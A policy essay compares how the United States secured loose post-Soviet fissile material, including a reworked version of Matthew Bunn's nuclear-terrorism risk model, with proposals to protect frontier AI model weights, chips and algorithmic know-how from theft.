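# Guarding Fissile Material Instead of Deterring Terrorists, as a Model for Securing AI Weights

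## Fissile material, model weights and the proposal to treat them alike

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, Russia and six other new states inherited hundreds of tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials used to make nuclear bombs. The people who guarded and handled it were soon going months without pay, and nobody had a complete list of the material or its locations. The United States responded by paying to secure it. Terrorist groups are hard to find and threaten, but they cannot make a bomb without material that only states can produce. In recent years some strategists have proposed protecting the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems the same way, by keeping the files that contain them and the specialised chips that run them out of such groups' hands.

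### What the Soviet Union left behind

The physicist Frank von Hippel (1995), in *Fissile Material Security in the Post‐Cold‐War World*, put Soviet production at 100 to 200 tonnes of plutonium and about 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, put it at about 200 and 1,200 tonnes. Much of this material was inside weapons, under comparatively good military guard. The worry was the rest, which GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) later estimated at about 650 tonnes in forms attractive to thieves. It was held at 80 to 100 research institutes, fuel plants, naval stores and weapons factories, and one US official thought there might be 35 more such sites.

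The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium is enough for one nuclear explosive. One ten-thousandth of 650 tonnes is 65 kilograms, so a loss too small to show up in ordinary industrial bookkeeping could have been enough for two.

Soviet controls relied on watching people. According to GAO, the state put its weapons complex in closed, secret cities, had the KGB screen and monitor the staff, and allowed nobody to handle material unless two employees and a security officer were present. Violations brought severe punishment. Bookkeeping mattered less. Clerks kept paper records to monitor production, and the plants did not make complete physical inventories. Some managers may have kept material off the books to cover later shortfalls against their quotas. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security quoted in The Foreign Service Journal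 (2007), said the whole point of the controls had been "to keep American spies out". Theft was a minor concern because a thief in a closed country had nowhere to sell the material.

That arrangement broke down once borders opened and wages went unpaid. An official at one large site in the weapons complex told GAO that his workers had gone months without pay, that outsiders now entered the closed city without anyone knowing their background, and that thieves had taken platinum and gold from the site, though no nuclear material. At a physics institute in Obninsk, the auditors found staff still counting 70,000 to 80,000 small fuel discs containing uranium or plutonium, and nobody could give an exact number. In Kazakhstan, officials came across uranium left over from a cancelled naval reactor programme, enough for more than two dozen weapons. Guards at Russian nuclear weapons facilities also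 went unpaid for months at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Loose Nukes*. In Tbilisi, during Georgia's civil war, scientists took turns guarding 10 kilograms of highly enriched uranium "with sticks and garden rakes", according to The Foreign Service Journal.

Most of the detailed evidence dates from 1994 to 1996, when GAO's auditors did their work, so it shows conditions a few years after the Soviet breakup. It is harder to say how bad things were in the first months.

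Von Hippel reported that police had intercepted kilograms of highly enriched uranium and smaller amounts of plutonium in Russia, the Czech Republic and Germany, apparently from Russian facilities. GAO found no direct evidence of an organised black market, but seizures are a poor measure of theft. *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism* (Bunn, 2009) counted some 18 confirmed cases worldwide of theft or loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In virtually all the known cases, nobody had noticed that the material was missing until someone seized it, so the records would probably not have revealed thefts that police never intercepted.

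The first American response focused on finished weapons, and guarding the material became the strategy gradually. In 1991 there were 3,429 Soviet strategic warheads outside Russia, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). *The CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) listed the "seizure, theft, sale, or use of nuclear weapons or components" among the dangers and allowed the president to spend up to $400 million. Its list of dangers does not mention loose uranium or plutonium. President George H. W. Bush signed the Act on 12 December 1991, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. In 1993 the programme that grew out of it, Cooperative Threat Reduction (or Nunn–Lugar, after the two senators behind it), began to cover material as well. The United States did not extend this work to every known site that held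 bomb material outside weapons until fiscal year 1996.

### Why the material is the hard part

Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Here the term means highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Less than one percent of natural uranium is the isotope U-235, and raising that share takes an enrichment plant. Uranium that is at least 20 percent U-235 counts as highly enriched. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, where it is mixed with intensely radioactive waste, and separating it takes a reprocessing plant. Both routes need large, expensive, specialised facilities that are hard to hide and take years to build.

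GAO calls uranium and plutonium "direct-use" if they can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor and are not radioactive enough to be dangerous to carry. It wrote that stealing such material would let a country or a terrorist group build weapons without paying for the plants needed to produce it. Most of the civilian nuclear industry does not handle such material, because fresh power-station fuel is too weakly enriched, and spent fuel is highly radioactive and needs reprocessing first. A policy of guarding bomb material can therefore leave most nuclear power stations alone, which makes the task much smaller than it sounds.

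Bunn notes that the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme of the 1940s, devoted more than 90 percent of its effort to making fissile material. He writes that no terrorist group today could plausibly produce the material itself. But repeated government studies, he adds, have concluded that a technically sophisticated group that obtained some might be able to build a crude bomb. Von Hippel also called lack of access to the material the biggest obstacle to building nuclear weapons, for both states and terrorists.

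Obtaining fissile material is the hardest step in building a nuclear bomb, but not the only one. *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11*, written for Issues in Science and Technology just after the 2004 US presidential election, ranks a nuclear explosion among the most difficult attacks a terrorist group could attempt, and Bunn saw no convincing evidence that any group had obtained either the material or the expertise. The case for guarding the material holds even if stealing it would not guarantee a bomb, because nuclear specialists agree that it is the one ingredient a group cannot make for itself.

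### What an AI model is, and what it takes to make one

The AI systems at issue are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Training sets these numbers automatically. A computer gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training shape the model's conduct, for example by teaching it to refuse certain requests. When training ends, the weights are stored as a file. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference and does not change the weights.

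Training a model and running it both need compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculation they supply, but in very different amounts. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes tens of thousands of AI chips and months of work. They also note that the leading companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. Running one copy of the trained model takes a tiny fraction of that compute, although the largest models still need one or a few servers, each with several advanced chips.

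Who can run a model depends on who holds the weights. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, defines a closed model as one that users can reach only through the developer's own interface, such as a chatbot or an API. The weights stay on servers that the developer controls, so it can monitor requests, refuse them or cut users off. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. (An open-source model also includes the training code and access to the data.) The developer can't monitor or recall a downloaded copy, and its new owner can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

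A company can also restrict access to a model more than usual. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted public access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software. The restriction would offer little protection if someone copied the weights.

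This is where the parallel with fissile material comes from. No terrorist group today can enrich uranium, and none can assemble tens of thousands of chips and the staff to train a frontier model on them. In both cases the finished product asks far less of whoever gets it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training directly with uranium enrichment and contains a warning that published weights would let a person with moderate expertise in machine learning bypass the compute that training requires. A stolen file would have the same effect for the thief. Its size would be some obstacle, since the weights of a large model can run to terabytes, but for anyone with unthrottled access the copying itself would be trivial, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

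The parallel is weaker for what happens after a theft. A group would use stolen uranium for one purpose, a nuclear explosion, whereas stolen weights would give it a capable assistant without supervision. The harm would then depend on what that model can do and what the group lacks. Most of today's models may not do much harm, but the proposals concern models that could seriously help with, say, engineering a pathogen or attacking a power grid.

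### Who proposes the comparison

Its best-known advocates are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who at the time headed the data company Scale AI. Their paper centers on a form of deterrence among great powers, in which each state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. They do not trust deterrence to work on "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, so they propose limiting those actors' capabilities instead.

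Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly follow the nuclear model. The goal of what they call compute security is "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", which means knowing where the chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them. They add a second barrier around the weights, which they want companies and governments to protect against well-resourced terrorist organisations and against insiders who might leak them out of conviction. They regard protection against a superpower's spies as implausible and not worth the cost. The third barrier is a set of safeguards on models that the public can use, such as refusals and identity checks.

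Their historical precedent is the American Nunn–Lugar programme. They write that unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia threatened everyone until the programme helped to contain the danger. Washington helped Moscow guard its stocks out of self-preservation, and they argue that it could urge Beijing to guard its chips for the same reason.

Irma Argüello, founder of the NPSGLOBAL Foundation, a non-profit organisation in Buenos Aires that works on non-proliferation, argues that bomb designs have existed for decades and that what matters is who can get the uranium or plutonium. In *Safety is not Enough* (2025), she writes that for AI, "model weights are the fissile core", because they concentrate everything that went into training. She adds that weights are not scarce and anyone can copy them, which in her view "collapses traditional notions of custody". She calls the nuclear analogy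 "a warning, not a template".

Advocates disagree about what the uranium of AI is. Hendrycks and colleagues say it is the chip, while Argüello says it is the file of model weights. If training resembles enrichment, chips look more like the enrichment plant and weights like its product, which favours Argüello's version. But chips have the physical properties that made nuclear material governable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips and nuclear material both have civilian and military uses, cost a great deal, come in countable quantities and pass through a concentrated supply chain. Weights share little of this. The choice matters in practice because guarding chips means tracking a great many objects across the world, while guarding weights means securing the computers of a small number of companies.

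Writing on AI policy often compares AI to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the scholarly literature, found that authors use such comparisons for several purposes that do not depend on the two technologies being alike, so the comparison's popularity is weak evidence that it fits. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology with no input that a few states can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Other critics, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), object that tens of firms and countries already develop AI, which makes its spread far harder to limit.

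Whether the nuclear strategy can serve as a model for AI depends first on whether guarding would do more than threats and policing against the groups in question. If it would, someone has to decide what to guard: chips, weights, or only the weights of models above some level of danger. Guarding may also not be feasible, since nuclear sites lost kilograms of metal without noticing and a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones within a few months, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. If that holds for dangerous abilities too, even perfect guarding of the leading models would delay the spread of those abilities for only a limited time.

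## Whether to guard the material or deter the group

A government that fears nuclear terrorism can try to influence the terrorist group or secure the material. Influencing the group usually means deterrence by punishment, in which the government threatens to retaliate and does enough policing and intelligence work to make the threat believable. Securing the material stops thefts, and it may also discourage a group from trying, because the attempt looks likely to fail. The political scientist Glenn Snyder called this second effect deterrence by denial in 1961.

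### Why threats look useless against terrorists

President George W. Bush's 2002 National Security Strategy states, "Traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy". In a RAND study from the same year, Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins called the concept of deterrence too limiting and too naive for the war on terrorism. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva 2006) argues against this view, starting with the conditions punishment needs in order to work.

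Deterrence requires an adversary that understands the threat and weighs costs against benefits. The threatener must be able to damage something the adversary values more than what it expects to gain by acting. The adversary must also believe that retaliation will follow if it acts and not otherwise, since a group that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back. The Soviet Union met these conditions. It had cities and a government that wanted to survive, and the path of a missile would have shown who fired it.

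Terrorist groups seem to meet almost none of the conditions for deterrence. Some commentators, mostly in the popular press, think terrorists are too irrational to weigh consequences. Others accept that they do but point out that a person prepared to die in an attack has little left to fear. Richard Betts, a specialist in security policy, adds that they "lack a return address", so a government wouldn't know where to retaliate. And if a group wants exactly what its enemy most wants to prevent, the enemy has nothing to offer it in exchange for restraint.

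After a nuclear attack, it may also be unclear who supplied the bomb. Investigators would have to use nuclear forensics, tracing isotopes in the debris back to the reactor or enrichment plant that made the material. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, in which the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press summarize their own research, reports that US officials have often complained in public about the limits of this technique. A government that expected to stay anonymous might not fear retaliation.

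### What a group and its backers can lose

Trager and Zagorcheva reject the claim that terrorists are too irrational to deter. They argue that groups, if not always their individual members, rank their goals and choose methods that serve them, and that suicide attacks spread because they had worked against democracies. Deterrence requires only that the likely consequences have some influence on a group's decisions.

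They take the willingness to die more seriously, and answer that a large attack involves many people who do not all share it. Such an attack needs leaders, financiers, recruiters, people who arrange travel and housing, and a sympathetic public. Financiers are sometimes less committed than the attackers, and governments that made it a priority have traced them. An attack also takes time to prepare. Mohammed Atta began planning and recruiting in Hamburg for the attacks of 11 September 2001 as early as 1996, and each stage after that gave the authorities a chance to step in.

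The length of the process matters because a calculating supporter should be easiest to deter in the early stages, when success is still remote. On Trager and Zagorcheva's account, he gives up when the risk of detection and punishment outweighs the benefit of a successful attack multiplied by its probability. If he thinks a plan has a one in twenty chance of success, the threat needed to stop him is a tenth as severe as it would be at even odds. Bunn (2008), in *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, told a US Senate committee that building and delivering even a crude nuclear bomb would be the most complex operation any terrorist group had ever carried out. By this reasoning, its early stages should be unusually easy to discourage.

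Trager and Zagorcheva propose deterring groups that will accept any personal risk by threatening their cause. Most of the 42 organisations then on the US State Department's terrorist list cared chiefly about a local conflict, and US involvement could decide the outcome. Washington could stay out as long as the group did not help al-Qaeda. Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the southern Philippines. The Philippine and US governments accommodated some of its political aims, and would continue to do so only if it refused to cooperate with al-Qaeda and its regional ally Jemaah Islamiah.

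They also cite Hezbollah. An Israeli bombardment in 1996 drove some 400,000 Lebanese from their homes but failed to stop the group's rockets. Under an agreement later that year, Hezbollah stopped attacking targets inside Israel and Israel stopped attacking Lebanese civilians. The agreement seemed to be holding when they wrote, but Israel and Hezbollah went to war in July 2006. Ten years of partial restraint is still more than sceptics of deterrence would have predicted, though it came from a group with a territory, a constituency and a state patron.

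Governments can sometimes locate terrorist groups to retaliate against. Al-Qaeda had known bases in Afghanistan until 2001, and governments have found members of more scattered groups when they spent enough on the search. They can also set back a group's goals without finding its members, for example by aiding the government it is fighting or restricting its fund-raising. But retaliation can backfire, because strikes that kill bystanders win recruits, and some groups hope to provoke such strikes.

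All this makes a fair case that threats can influence most terrorist groups, but nuclear terrorism may involve the exceptions. Trager and Zagorcheva concede that threats cannot deter a group that will run any risk and whose aims are precisely opposed to those of the state threatening it. They think few groups fit that description, and the only example they give for the United States is parts of the al-Qaeda network. Al-Qaeda is also the main group known to have sought a nuclear bomb. The other, the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo, had little in the way of a local political cause that a state could threaten.

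They warn that a group facing a credible threat may stop attacking for a while and use the time to prepare something bigger, and that a government could mistake the lull for success. This warning applies particularly to nuclear plots. Punishment can still work on the people around the group, such as its bankers and the local militias that might shelter it, but it can't be relied on to deter the core members.

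### Why a state would not hand over a bomb

A government is much easier to deter than a terrorist group. *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013) examined the fear that a hostile regime might secretly arm terrorists in order to attack without facing retaliation. This fear was one of the main justifications for invading Iraq in 2003, and a decade later it featured in arguments for bombing Iran's nuclear programme.

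The argument starts from the sponsor's motive. A leader who did not mind retaliation could launch the weapon himself, so giving it to terrorists makes sense only if he expects to stay anonymous. Lieber and Press found that investigators had identified those behind 73 percent of past attacks with many deaths, and 97 percent of attacks that killed ten or more people on the territory of the United States or a major ally. The rate rose with the number of dead because governments put more effort into the search. Investigators relied mostly on intercepted calls, informants, ordinary police work and tips from allies, and little on nuclear forensics.

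Identifying the group's sponsor would then be fairly easy. Few countries sponsor terrorism, and most groups have only one or two sponsors. A regime staking its survival on a group's discretion would choose one it had worked with for years, and investigators would check those long-standing ties first. Of the states that sponsored terrorism in 2013, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough fissile material to make one.

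None of those attacks was nuclear, so the 97 percent is an extrapolation, although the link between deaths and effort makes it a reasonable one. The bigger gap in the argument is negligence. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* traces every route by which a terrorist group could obtain a weapon to a state's deliberate act or its negligence, and Lieber and Press deal only with deliberate acts. Fear of retaliation does much less to prevent theft from a storeroom with a broken alarm or by an unpaid technician, because nobody in the government decided that the material should leave. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) states this limitation in its title.

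Threatening a government with destruction also stops working once its leaders think destruction is coming anyway. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, agrees that states are extremely unlikely to hand over a weapon deliberately. But he notes that before the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies made an exception for Saddam Hussein if he faced imminent overthrow or wanted revenge for an attack.

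### Bunn's model

Bunn's model was an attempt to compare policies by putting the whole chain of events, from a group's decision to a detonation, into one formula. He wrote that nobody could calculate the risk reliably, and offered the formula as a way to make assumptions explicit. The basic quantity is the chance that one serious attempt to obtain a weapon or material ends in a nuclear attack:

S = (sum over four routes of: share of attempts × chance of success) × W × D

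Here W is the chance that a group which has obtained the material can turn it into a working bomb, and D the chance that it then delivers and detonates the bomb. The routes are theft by outsiders, theft with the help of insiders, purchase on the black market, and supply by a state. If there are A attempts a year, all of them fail with probability (1 − S) raised to the power A, so the yearly probability of an attack is

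P = 1 − (1 − S)^A

In his worked example, Bunn assumed two capable groups, each with a 0.3 chance of making an attempt in a given year, which gives A = 0.6, or roughly one attempt every other year. He set W at 0.4 and D at 0.7. The table shows his values for the routes in this example and in the security-upgrade case he then describes.

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product | Chance after upgrades | Product after upgrades |
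|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider theft | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Insider theft | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.036 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.20 | | 0.111 |

An attempt therefore has a 20 percent chance of obtaining the material, and S = 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056. (The printed equation uses 0.5 for the state route instead of the 0.05 in the list of parameters, but the result is right.) The yearly probability is 1 − 0.944^0.6 = 0.034, and the ten-year probability is 1 − 0.966^10 = 0.29.

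Bunn estimated that an attack would cost $4 trillion, counting immediate destruction and some of the economic aftermath, so the expected loss comes to $1.17 trillion a decade.

The insider route contributes 45 percent of the chance of obtaining the material, and the state route only 5 percent. If no state ever handed anything over, the ten-year probability would fall from 29 to 28 percent. The state route's share is small partly because the figures already include the effect of deterrence. Bunn gave this route a low chance of success because he expected governments to fear retaliation.

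He acknowledges that the evidence for these numbers is thin. He counted three to six known attempts at acquisition in fifteen years. Two groups were active for most of that time, which gives a rate of 10 to 20 percent per group per year. He raised this to 30 percent, assuming that some attempts had gone undetected. Using only the known attempts would lower the ten-year figure to between 11 and 21 percent.

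He also knew of no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a nuclear site to steal material, which puzzled him, since some research reactors had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. In November 2007, after the article appeared, four armed men broke into South Africa's Pelindaba site, which stored hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. They spent 45 minutes inside the perimeter, and the guards did not engage them. It is not known whether they wanted the uranium.

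### Guarding and counterterrorism compared

Bunn uses the example to test two policies. In the first, better security halves the success rate of outsider and insider theft. It cuts black-market success by only 40 percent, because it doesn't affect material that thieves have already taken. Seeing worse odds, each group makes 20 percent fewer attempts. Then S = 0.111 × 0.28 = 0.031, A = 0.48, and the ten-year probability is 1 − (1 − 0.031)^4.8, or 14 percent, which is less than half of the original 29 percent.

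The other policy is a counterterrorism campaign that removes 20 percent of the groups and reduces the remaining groups' chance of success by 40 percent. Bunn's printed result of 9.4 percent, a threefold reduction, makes counterterrorism look clearly better than guarding, but it depends on a mistake. The calculation multiplies 0.034 by 0.6 to get a success rate of 0.02 per attempt. The 0.034 is the yearly probability of an attack, which already accounts for there being only 0.6 attempts a year, and the calculation then applies the frequency of attempts a second time.

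Reducing the success rate per attempt by 40 percent lowers it from 0.056 to 0.0336. With 1.6 groups making 0.3 attempts each per year, A is 0.48, and the yearly probability is 1 − 0.9664^0.48 = 0.016, which comes to 15 percent over ten years.

| Case | Attempts a year | Success per attempt | Yearly probability | Ten-year probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 0.60 | 5.6% | 3.4% | 29% |
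| Security upgrades | 0.48 | 3.1% | 1.5% | 14% |
| Counterterrorism, as printed | 0.48 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| Counterterrorism, corrected | 0.48 | 3.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Both policies, corrected | 0.38 | 1.9% | 0.7% | 7% |

The two policies come out nearly equal because their hypothetical inputs were similar. Both examples reduce attempts to 0.48 a year, and one reduces success per attempt by 40 percent and the other by about 45 percent. The one-point difference between the results isn't meaningful. Which policy is better depends on the reductions a government could achieve for its money, and the formula doesn't include costs. Bunn recommended combining the two, and if their effects multiply, the ten-year figure drops to about 7 percent.

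### Knowing where the material is

Bunn's best argument for guarding is separate from his formula. He writes that the great advantage of locking up weapons and material at their source is "the certainty of location". The state that owns the material knows which buildings it is in. Once the material is stolen, it could be anywhere, and Bunn thinks recovering it becomes a thousand times harder.

The scale of the two tasks supports him. Weapons and their essential ingredients were in hundreds of buildings in some 40 countries, he wrote in *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11*. That list is long but finite, so people can work through it. The material for a bomb would fit in a suitcase or two, gives off little radiation, and could cross a border anywhere along thousands of kilometres. Turning it into a bomb might take only a small team and an ordinary machine shop. He saw little chance that the United States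 could find a terrorist bomb within 48 hours, even if it knew which city the bomb was in.

But that certainty depends on good records, which the Soviet successor states did not have. As late as 2008, Bunn testified that nobody had completed a worldwide list of stockpiles ranked by risk of theft. Guards also know much less about the thief than about the material. A group may respond to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons, and Bunn says no one knows for sure the upper limit of its capabilities.

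Guarding still requires much less information than punishment does. A guard doesn't have to know who the group is, where it lives, or what it is afraid of losing. A willingness to die doesn't help the group much either, since its members presumably want to die in an attack that works. Trager and Zagorcheva think denial can work against every type of group they consider, including the fanatical ones that punishment cannot deter.

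Bunn's upgrade example lets us separate this deterrent effect from the physical effect of better security. If security improved but groups tried as often as before, the ten-year probability would fall from 29 to 17 percent. The further drop to 14 percent comes from attempts that groups decide not to make. Most of the benefit in the example would therefore remain even if better security deterred no one. Deterrence by punishment, by contrast, works only if the threat persuades groups not to try.

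Denial can also push groups towards other methods or targets. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassination, which killed about as many people. Al-Qaeda chose the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because buildings elsewhere were better protected. A shift from stealing uranium to using conventional bombs would be an improvement, though still terrible. But thieves could instead move from a well-guarded site to a poorly guarded one, which is why Bunn wanted upgrades wherever the material was, not only in Russia.

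### How far to trust the numbers

Some people doubt that the danger is large enough to justify much of this. A Cato Institute chapter on nuclear alarmism argues that when the Cold War ended, alarmists transferred their fears from the superpowers' arsenals to small states and then to "tiny groups of diabolical terrorists". The political scientist John Mueller, the best-known sceptic, stresses that a group must get many things right in succession, and has put the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack at around one in three billion.

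Multiplying the odds of many steps easily produces very small probabilities. Twenty steps with a one-in-three chance each give about one in 3.5 billion. Bunn's model has three steps: obtaining the material, building the bomb, and delivering it. Dividing the work more finely should not change the overall probability, because a group that has completed ten steps has shown it is competent and has better odds on the eleventh. Giving every step the same poor odds ignores this. But a single generous estimate for a broad step can leave out obstacles, and Bunn's 0.4 for building a working bomb covers many separate tasks.

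Bunn's own testimony supports Mueller's basic point. He told the Senate committee that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo had both run into difficulties despite having money and people, and that al-Qaeda seemed to have put more of its effort into conventional attacks.

At the other extreme, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the following decade was more likely than not. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) compare this with Mueller's figure and report expert estimates of the yearly probability from one in three billion to more than one in two. That range is slightly too wide, because Allison's estimate covered a decade and works out to nearer 7 percent a year. The estimates still differ by a factor of about 200 million.

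Downes and Hobbs conclude that the risk can't meaningfully be given a number. Insurers can estimate the chance of a road accident from a long record of accidents. Without such a record, experts can state a degree of belief, but they need comparable events to calibrate it against, and for nuclear terrorism there are hardly any. Bunn's figures for the black market, for instance, rest on two groups, neither of which succeeded. Downes and Hobbs call this kind of danger a "virtual risk" and give an alien invasion as a typical example. The comparison seems too strong, since people have stolen highly enriched uranium and groups have tried to buy it, but there is no record of the whole sequence through to an attack.

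Their more specific objection is to the form of the model. Engineers developed such chains, known as event trees, for reactors, where a valve fails at a roughly constant rate, but terrorists change their plans when security improves. Bunn has to enter the probability that a group chooses the black market, even though that choice is what the analyst wants to find out and depends on the group's whole strategy and on how well everything else is guarded. Bunn recognised the problem and entered a 20 percent fall in attempts by hand, as a guess at how groups would respond.

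Downes and Hobbs think such models are useful for structuring an analyst's thinking and for giving people who disagree something specific to disagree about. The National Academies, the scientific advisory body to the US government, took a similar view in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), saying that quantitative and qualitative methods can help assess specific components of the risk despite the lack of direct evidence. Bunn's formula is useful in this way, because a reader who thinks insiders are less corruptible than Bunn assumed can change one number and see how the result changes.

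Guarding can be justified even if the total risk is quite uncertain. US programmes to secure nuclear weapons, material and expertise abroad cost just over $1 billion a year in the mid-2000s. If an attack would cause a $4 trillion loss, a programme at that price that halved the risk would pay for itself at any yearly probability above one in 2,000, about one-seventieth of Bunn's estimate. At Mueller's figure, the expected loss is some $1,300 a year and no programme would be worth funding. Someone can therefore support guarding without accepting the 29 percent, as long as they think Mueller's number is far too low.

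### What the choice rests on

Guarding fissile material became the sensible centre of the nuclear strategy because terrorists could not make the material and its owners could know where it was. Both facts hold regardless of how many groups want a bomb or how they think. Threats were a useful addition against those who could be threatened, first governments, then financiers and allied militias.

At present, no terrorist group can train a frontier model. Until a theft, a company can know which of its servers hold the weights, just as a laboratory can know which vault holds its uranium, so guarding them there has the same advantage over searching. Police who recover a stolen kilogram of uranium have removed it from circulation, but if they find a stolen weight file, they can't know how many other copies exist. This strengthens the case for preventing theft and makes each failure more permanent.

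Threats against governments would probably also work less well for AI weights. Lieber and Press's argument depends on an attack so terrible that investigators would do everything they could to trace it and retaliation would be certain. A state that passed on stolen weights could expect the harm to be slower and more ambiguous, perhaps a series of cyberattacks that the group might have managed with another model. The victims would find it harder to prove where the weights came from and to justify destroying a government over them.

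## Deciding what to guard in AI

The American programmes guarded highly enriched uranium and plutonium and left most of the nuclear industry alone. They could be this selective because the materials have four properties. Every nuclear bomb needs one of the two materials, and a terrorist group cannot make either. They are scarce enough that someone could, in principle, list every building that holds them, and a government can lock them up without stopping ordinary nuclear power.

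The last property never held completely. Some research reactors and naval reactors ran on highly enriched uranium, so their operators could not simply lock it away. But these users were few enough that guards could follow the material to them. Losing one of the other properties would have done more damage. If a group could have enriched uranium itself, perfect security at every Russian storeroom would only have led it to build its own plant.

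### Weights, chips and know-how

A group seeking dangerous AI could try to get a model's weights, the chips that train and run it, or the know-how to turn chips and data into a model. The table compares each with fissile material.

| Property | Fissile material | Model weights | AI chips | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm requires it | Yes | Sometimes; a group might manage with a weaker model or none | Yes for training, but a few servers can run a finished model | Yes for training; much less for running a stolen model |
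| The group cannot make it | Yes | Yes, while training stays expensive | Yes | Doubtful, since other people rediscover or publish it |
| It is scarce | Yes | Yes, until someone steals or publishes a copy | Yes at the factory, less so in use | No |
| Its owner can lock it up without stopping normal use | Mostly | Yes | No | Only at a high cost to research |

Weights are better suited to guarding than uranium on the last property, because customers can use a closed model without having the file, while the operator of a research reactor must keep the uranium on site.

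Weights are less essential to an attack than fissile material is. Nobody has made a nuclear bomb without fissile material, but hackers have shut down parts of a power grid without a frontier model. Guest commentators in AI Frontiers compare AI's contribution to weapons of mass destruction with that of having more physics PhDs, which also makes such weapons easier for a country to acquire. The case for guarding a model's weights therefore depends on how much the model adds to what a group could already do, which may be very little for one model and a great deal for its successor.

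According to the same commentators, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Once the chips leave the factory, they spread out among many users. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably accounted for less than half. Guards at the leading developers would therefore miss most of the world's chips. Governments can try to keep track of chips, but they can't lock them up as they do plutonium, because a chip in a vault is no use to the company that bought it.

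A shortage of chips would also do little to stop a group that already had the weights. Epoch AI reports that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. The shortage matters most before the theft, because it is the main reason the group has to steal a model instead of training one.

### RAND's study of know-how

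Know-how has received less attention than weights. The fullest treatment is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published in July by the research organisation RAND. It examines what it would take to protect "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. The study adapts an earlier RAND framework for protecting weights and lists 44 ways an outsider could obtain an insight, in nine categories. Most carried over from the study of weights, but six were new, mainly because people can communicate an insight to each other.

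Insights are harder to guard than weights because they exist in more places. Weights are a file, and the earlier framework already required companies to keep it on servers and off laptops at the second of its five security levels. An insight may exist at once as code on a researcher's machine, a page of documentation, a slide for executives and a memory in several people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think isolating insights completely is extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. They also found little connection between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. For example, the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

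The twenty AI and security specialists who contributed to the study worried most about employees who talk too freely, staff who leave, and agents who cultivate either group. They rated several of the 44 routes as feasible even for amateurs, because those routes depend on the defender's mistakes. These are expert judgements, not counts of actual leaks, but they fit the nuclear experience, in which insiders were also the hardest thieves to stop.

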